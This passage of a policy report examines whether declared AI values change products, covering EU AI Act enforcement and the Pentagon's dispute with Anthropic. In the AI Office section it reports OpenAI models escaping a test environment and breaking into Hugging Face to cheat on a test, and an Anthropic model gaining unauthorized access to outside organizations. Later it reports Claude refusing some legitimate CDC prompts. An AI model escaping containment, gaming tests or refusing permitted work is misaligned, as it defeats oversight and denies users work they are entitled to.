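On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Neither that step nor Ofcom's was a finding that X had broken the law. X had announced both changes before the formal EU proceedings began, so the proceedings can't have caused them, though the Commission had already been criticizing X in public.

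The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images didn't exist at the time, but regulators could use it if something similar happened again.

### Older law and declared values

Most of these product changes would probably have happened without any declaration of AI values:

| Product change | Where it applied | Legal power behind the demand | Likely role of an AI value declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
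| New data rules at BaiChuan, better filters at 360 and DeepInsight | China, possibly elsewhere | Rules on generative AI | Large for political content, small for pornography |
| ChatGPT's objection form and age question | Europe (form), Italy (age question) | Data protection law | Small |
| Clearer warnings in DeepSeek | Italy | Consumer law | Small |
| Google's fix after the answer about Modi | Unclear | Minister's complaint, citing platform rules | Small |
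| Blocked Grok posts | Turkey | Law against insulting the president | None |
| Limits on Grok's image editing | Partly worldwide, partly where illegal | Mainly laws on platforms and sexual images | Small |

Declarations may have had some indirect influence. A regulator whose government has spent years talking about trustworthy AI may act faster, and its officials may find it easier to justify an investigation. This influence is hard to rule out, but regulators could have enforced any of the older laws without it.

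The older laws are also easier to enforce than vaguely worded declarations, because an official can usually recognize an indecent picture or a missing privacy notice, and the law already sets a penalty. The AI Act is a better test of whether declared AI values can change products, because the EU derived much of it from its own declared principles.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

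In its enforcement, the Commission invokes human oversight more often than any other value. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin in October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission can request information, inspect models, order recalls and require a developer to reduce a risk. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Refusing to answer a request for information can lead to a separate fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

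The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risks and safeguards with developers. It has held them since 2025, and the European Commission presents the formal powers as a fallback when talking isn't enough. A regulation on how the Commission uses those powers to evaluate models and conduct cases that may end in a fine came into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

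The dialogues make the effects of the Act harder to measure. If a developer changed a safeguard after a private conversation in early 2026, outsiders would see the new safeguard but not the demand that led to it. A study that counted only formal orders would find no effect.

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) reports 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By either count, the unit is small compared with the companies it supervises, though it can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

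National authorities share the work of enforcing the bans and the transparency rules, and many of them started late. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

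Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them.

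More than 30 companies received requests about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for not replying.

None of these questions is about what a model should say. A developer could answer all of them fully, and even improve its security considerably, without changing how its model replies to users. The questions about monitoring are the most closely related to deployed behavior, since a company that watches for misuse may suspend accounts or tighten a filter.

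### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen at first didn't name the companies that had received requests, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT. The Commission was concerned about two incidents from the summer. According to Stan, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations during testing.

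*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. It isn't clear whether they were in the August round or received their first requests later.

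Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, in effect, that the Office won't police testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which relays both statements, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

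The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power but doesn't show that the Act provides it. People familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg another argument: the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the safer argument, at least against a company that already sells models with systemic risk in Europe, because it has a continuing duty to assess and reduce those risks.

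The European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

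Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

### Whether any model has changed

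As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine, recall or order to reduce a risk under these rules, and no public evidence links its requests to a change in what a model says, refuses or does. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and a developer can take longer than that to train and release a new model. Developers may also have made changes without disclosing them.

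The companies seem likely to make some changes to how they test their models, given the questions the Commission asked in November. But, as with the White House accord, the incidents had already given them strong reasons to act. Better containment would also change how they run tests, which users of the finished product might not notice.

The transparency rules have produced something closer to a product change. Since 2 August, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and more than 180 organizations have signed a code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, has extended its hidden marks and content credentials to audio, as 高 reports. The EU rules are a plausible reason, but OpenAI already used both methods for other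 content and might have added audio anyway.

In an open letter in November, three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with stronger measures where necessary. According to Uuk, they also complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims such as evaluation results.

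An order to reduce a specific risk would be much more informative than another round of questions. It would include a defined demand and a deadline, so researchers could test the model before and after that date, in Europe and elsewhere.

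## Military principles, company limits and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department has had its own AI principles since 2020, but Anthropic set the firmest limits on how the department could use its Claude models. Anthropic's contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding. When Anthropic refused to drop these prohibitions in February 2026, the government moved to shut it out of military work. There is no known case in which the government's principles or the company's contract terms stopped the military from using Claude for something it wanted to do.

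### What the Pentagon has declared

The Pentagon adopted five AI principles in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People should use AI systems with judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they use them. They should take steps to minimize unintended bias, understand how a system works, test it for defined uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves. If analysts use a model to summarize intelligence, for instance, traceability would mean they can find out which reports a summary came from.

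The department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons. It allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, though many of them need senior officials' approval before development and again before deployment. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. An officer who approves every shot would satisfy it, and so might one who sends a weapon to search an area and lets it choose the target.

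The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Much of its content is similar to the 2020 principles. Its recommendations to states also include training their staff not to trust automated output too readily.

The political declaration was never legally binding, so a government can disregard it without withdrawing. The principles and the directive are internal policies that the department can change on its own, and their current standing is uncertain. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The relevant section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed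 Realism". This suggests a change of attitude toward responsible AI, but not necessarily a repeal of the principles.

The court doesn't mention the principles, the directive or the declaration in its account of the facts, although autonomous weapons were half of the dispute. The omission is some evidence that the declared values played little part in the negotiations.

### Limits in the contract and in the model

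Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through training, monitoring software that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies. Claude Gov's monitoring software can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the risk scores it records. The military's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always contained the two prohibitions.

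The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce the policy. An officer who used Claude Gov to sort through Americans' messages would have broken a contract, but the model would still have answered unless its training led it to refuse.

Training limits the model's answers more directly. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts even though no contract term prohibited the work. The CDC presumably had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

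### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that restricting the military to lawful uses would therefore not be enough. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it preferred.

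The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having a say in military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Outside the government, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

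The Pentagon has a strong argument against having to get a supplier's approval in the middle of a battle, but a weaker one against a fixed prohibition that the buyer knows about in advance and can plan around. The Pentagon had accepted these two prohibitions for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The government's measures

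Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier to protect sensitive systems from threats such as sabotage. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

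The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

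In the memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied in court that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. That lack of access also slightly helps the government's case, because if a deployed model refused something the military urgently needed, Anthropic would have to supply a newly trained model and couldn't fix the problem quickly.

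### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

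| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a supply chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Claude itself pose a particular risk? | No more than any other opaque AI model | Yes, because its built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks |
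| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The different wording of the two statutes may explain part of the disagreement, since a stubborn American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, concluded that even the broader statute didn't authorize the exclusion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

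Both courts used timing to infer the government's motive. According to the ruling extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic had called for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still done business with it. The California court made the same observation about the usage restrictions, which were also old. The change came in February, when Anthropic publicly refused a new demand. The refusal was both a contract decision and a public criticism, so timing alone can't show which the government was reacting to.

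The scope of the measures is better evidence of the government's motive. Barring civilian agencies from dealing with Anthropic, or contractors from unrelated business with it, does little to protect military systems. This supports the California court's view that the government wanted to make an example of the company. It is weaker evidence of the motive for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

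After the August ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude. A government lawyer had said the military would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. TechSpot reported that some other federal agencies continued to use the company's models.

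On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling and the exclusion from military supply therefore appear to stand as of early December 2026.

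### The same demand in civilian purchasing

A similar demand appeared in the General Services Administration's draft contract clause of 6 March, which also contained the neutrality terms. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts points out that the clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms. A civilian agency could then have ignored a prohibition like Anthropic's.

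GSA dated the draft clause February 2026, so its staff probably wrote it while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating. The wording is close to the Pentagon's, but no public document shows that GSA copied it.

Pullin and colleagues note that the March draft also barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs because of its vendor's discretionary policies. This ban was the most direct attempt in the episode to control deployed behavior. The license would have changed what officials could do with a model, but the ban would also have changed how the model answered them, because a vendor would have had to retrain its model or supply a special version.

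GSA dropped both provisions in June. Its new draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to features the vendor already sells commercially. The final clause probably kept the narrower license, since GSA had by then conceded more to industry on other points, but this is unconfirmed.

### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. American forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, and the US version ran partly on Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The phase-out period allowed the military to keep using Claude.

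Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true, because a model can rank targets that people or other software have already found.

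That morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). A preliminary military investigation found that officers had generated the coordinates from outdated intelligence that still showed the school as part of a neighboring Iranian base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

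Sources later told CNN that officials had also disregarded alerts in the military's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, people overrode a problem that the software had flagged.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. It reportedly received the investigation in April, according to lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee later voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it. Newsweek reported that it was still unreleased in late November.

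Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said that even if the military had used Claude in the strike, this would not have violated Anthropic's limits, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". In June he also said he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, and nobody has publicly established one. The explanation about old intelligence doesn't settle the question, because Claude might have ranked the school as a target based on the wrong label, or might never have processed it.

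Amodei's argument shows that the prohibition on autonomous warfare is narrow. It applies only when no person makes the decision, so even a hurried approval satisfies it. The department's own directive would have added little restriction in this case, because it mainly regulates weapons, and Maven is software that advises the people who use them.

### What would show that human judgment mattered

A signature on each strike order would show that a person approved it, but not that the person considered it carefully. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, which gives some reason to doubt that each strike received careful review. But many people worked in parallel, and officers may have studied many of the targets months earlier. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target.

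If Maven keeps records, they could be much more informative. Investigators could check how long each reviewer spent on a suggested target, whether the reviewer opened recent images, who dismissed which alerts, and how often reviewers rejected suggestions. But a 2% rejection rate could mean either that the software was usually right or that reviewers approved its suggestions with little scrutiny.

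The military could test these explanations by planting errors in a training exercise. Suppose it inserted 100 targets based on outdated intelligence without telling the reviewers. If they caught 90, human judgment would be a real safeguard, but if they caught only 10, it would be mostly a formality. Running the exercise at wartime speed and again at a slower pace would show how much the safeguard depends on how much time reviewers have.

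Even if reviewers checked targets well, that wouldn't prove the declared principle was the reason, since armies checked targets long before anyone wrote principles for AI. A design document that cites the directive or the 2020 principles as the reason for a feature, such as the alerts about old intelligence, would be better evidence. Such a document would show that the principles influenced the software, but in Minab they apparently didn't influence the people who dismissed its warnings.

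### Which limits did more

Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's principles. The terms prohibited two uses outright, while the Pentagon's documents mostly prescribe care, testing and review. The terms were also harder for the Pentagon to remove, because it can rewrite its own directive but needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

| Limit | What it applies to | Who can change it | Known case of stopping a use of Claude |
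| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 principles | How the military develops and uses AI | The Pentagon | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | None |
| 2023 political declaration | Endorsing governments' conduct | Each government can disregard it | None |
| Anthropic's usage policy | What the customer does with Claude | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | None |
| Claude's training | What Claude answers | Anthropic | Refused CDC prompts in 2025 |

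The Pentagon's reaction suggests that it thought the contract terms had some force. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The military may have avoided prohibited uses because of the contract, or it may not yet have wanted them.

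The government influenced Claude's answers mostly through ordinary purchasing. National security customers asked for a version suited to their work, and Anthropic built Claude Gov for them. None of the three declarations required it to do so. Anthropic attributed the CDC's problem to the agency's use of the commercial model rather than Claude Gov.

The terms also applied to only one company's product. If a replacement model will do what Anthropic prohibited, the prohibition delayed the Pentagon by a few months at most. The replacement may have limits of its own, since OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, though Amodei dismissed it in an internal memo as "safety theater". Investigators with access to classified records could compare how the military used Claude before the removal with how it used other models afterward. If mass surveillance or autonomous attacks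 began only after the switch, Anthropic's terms had probably prevented them until then.
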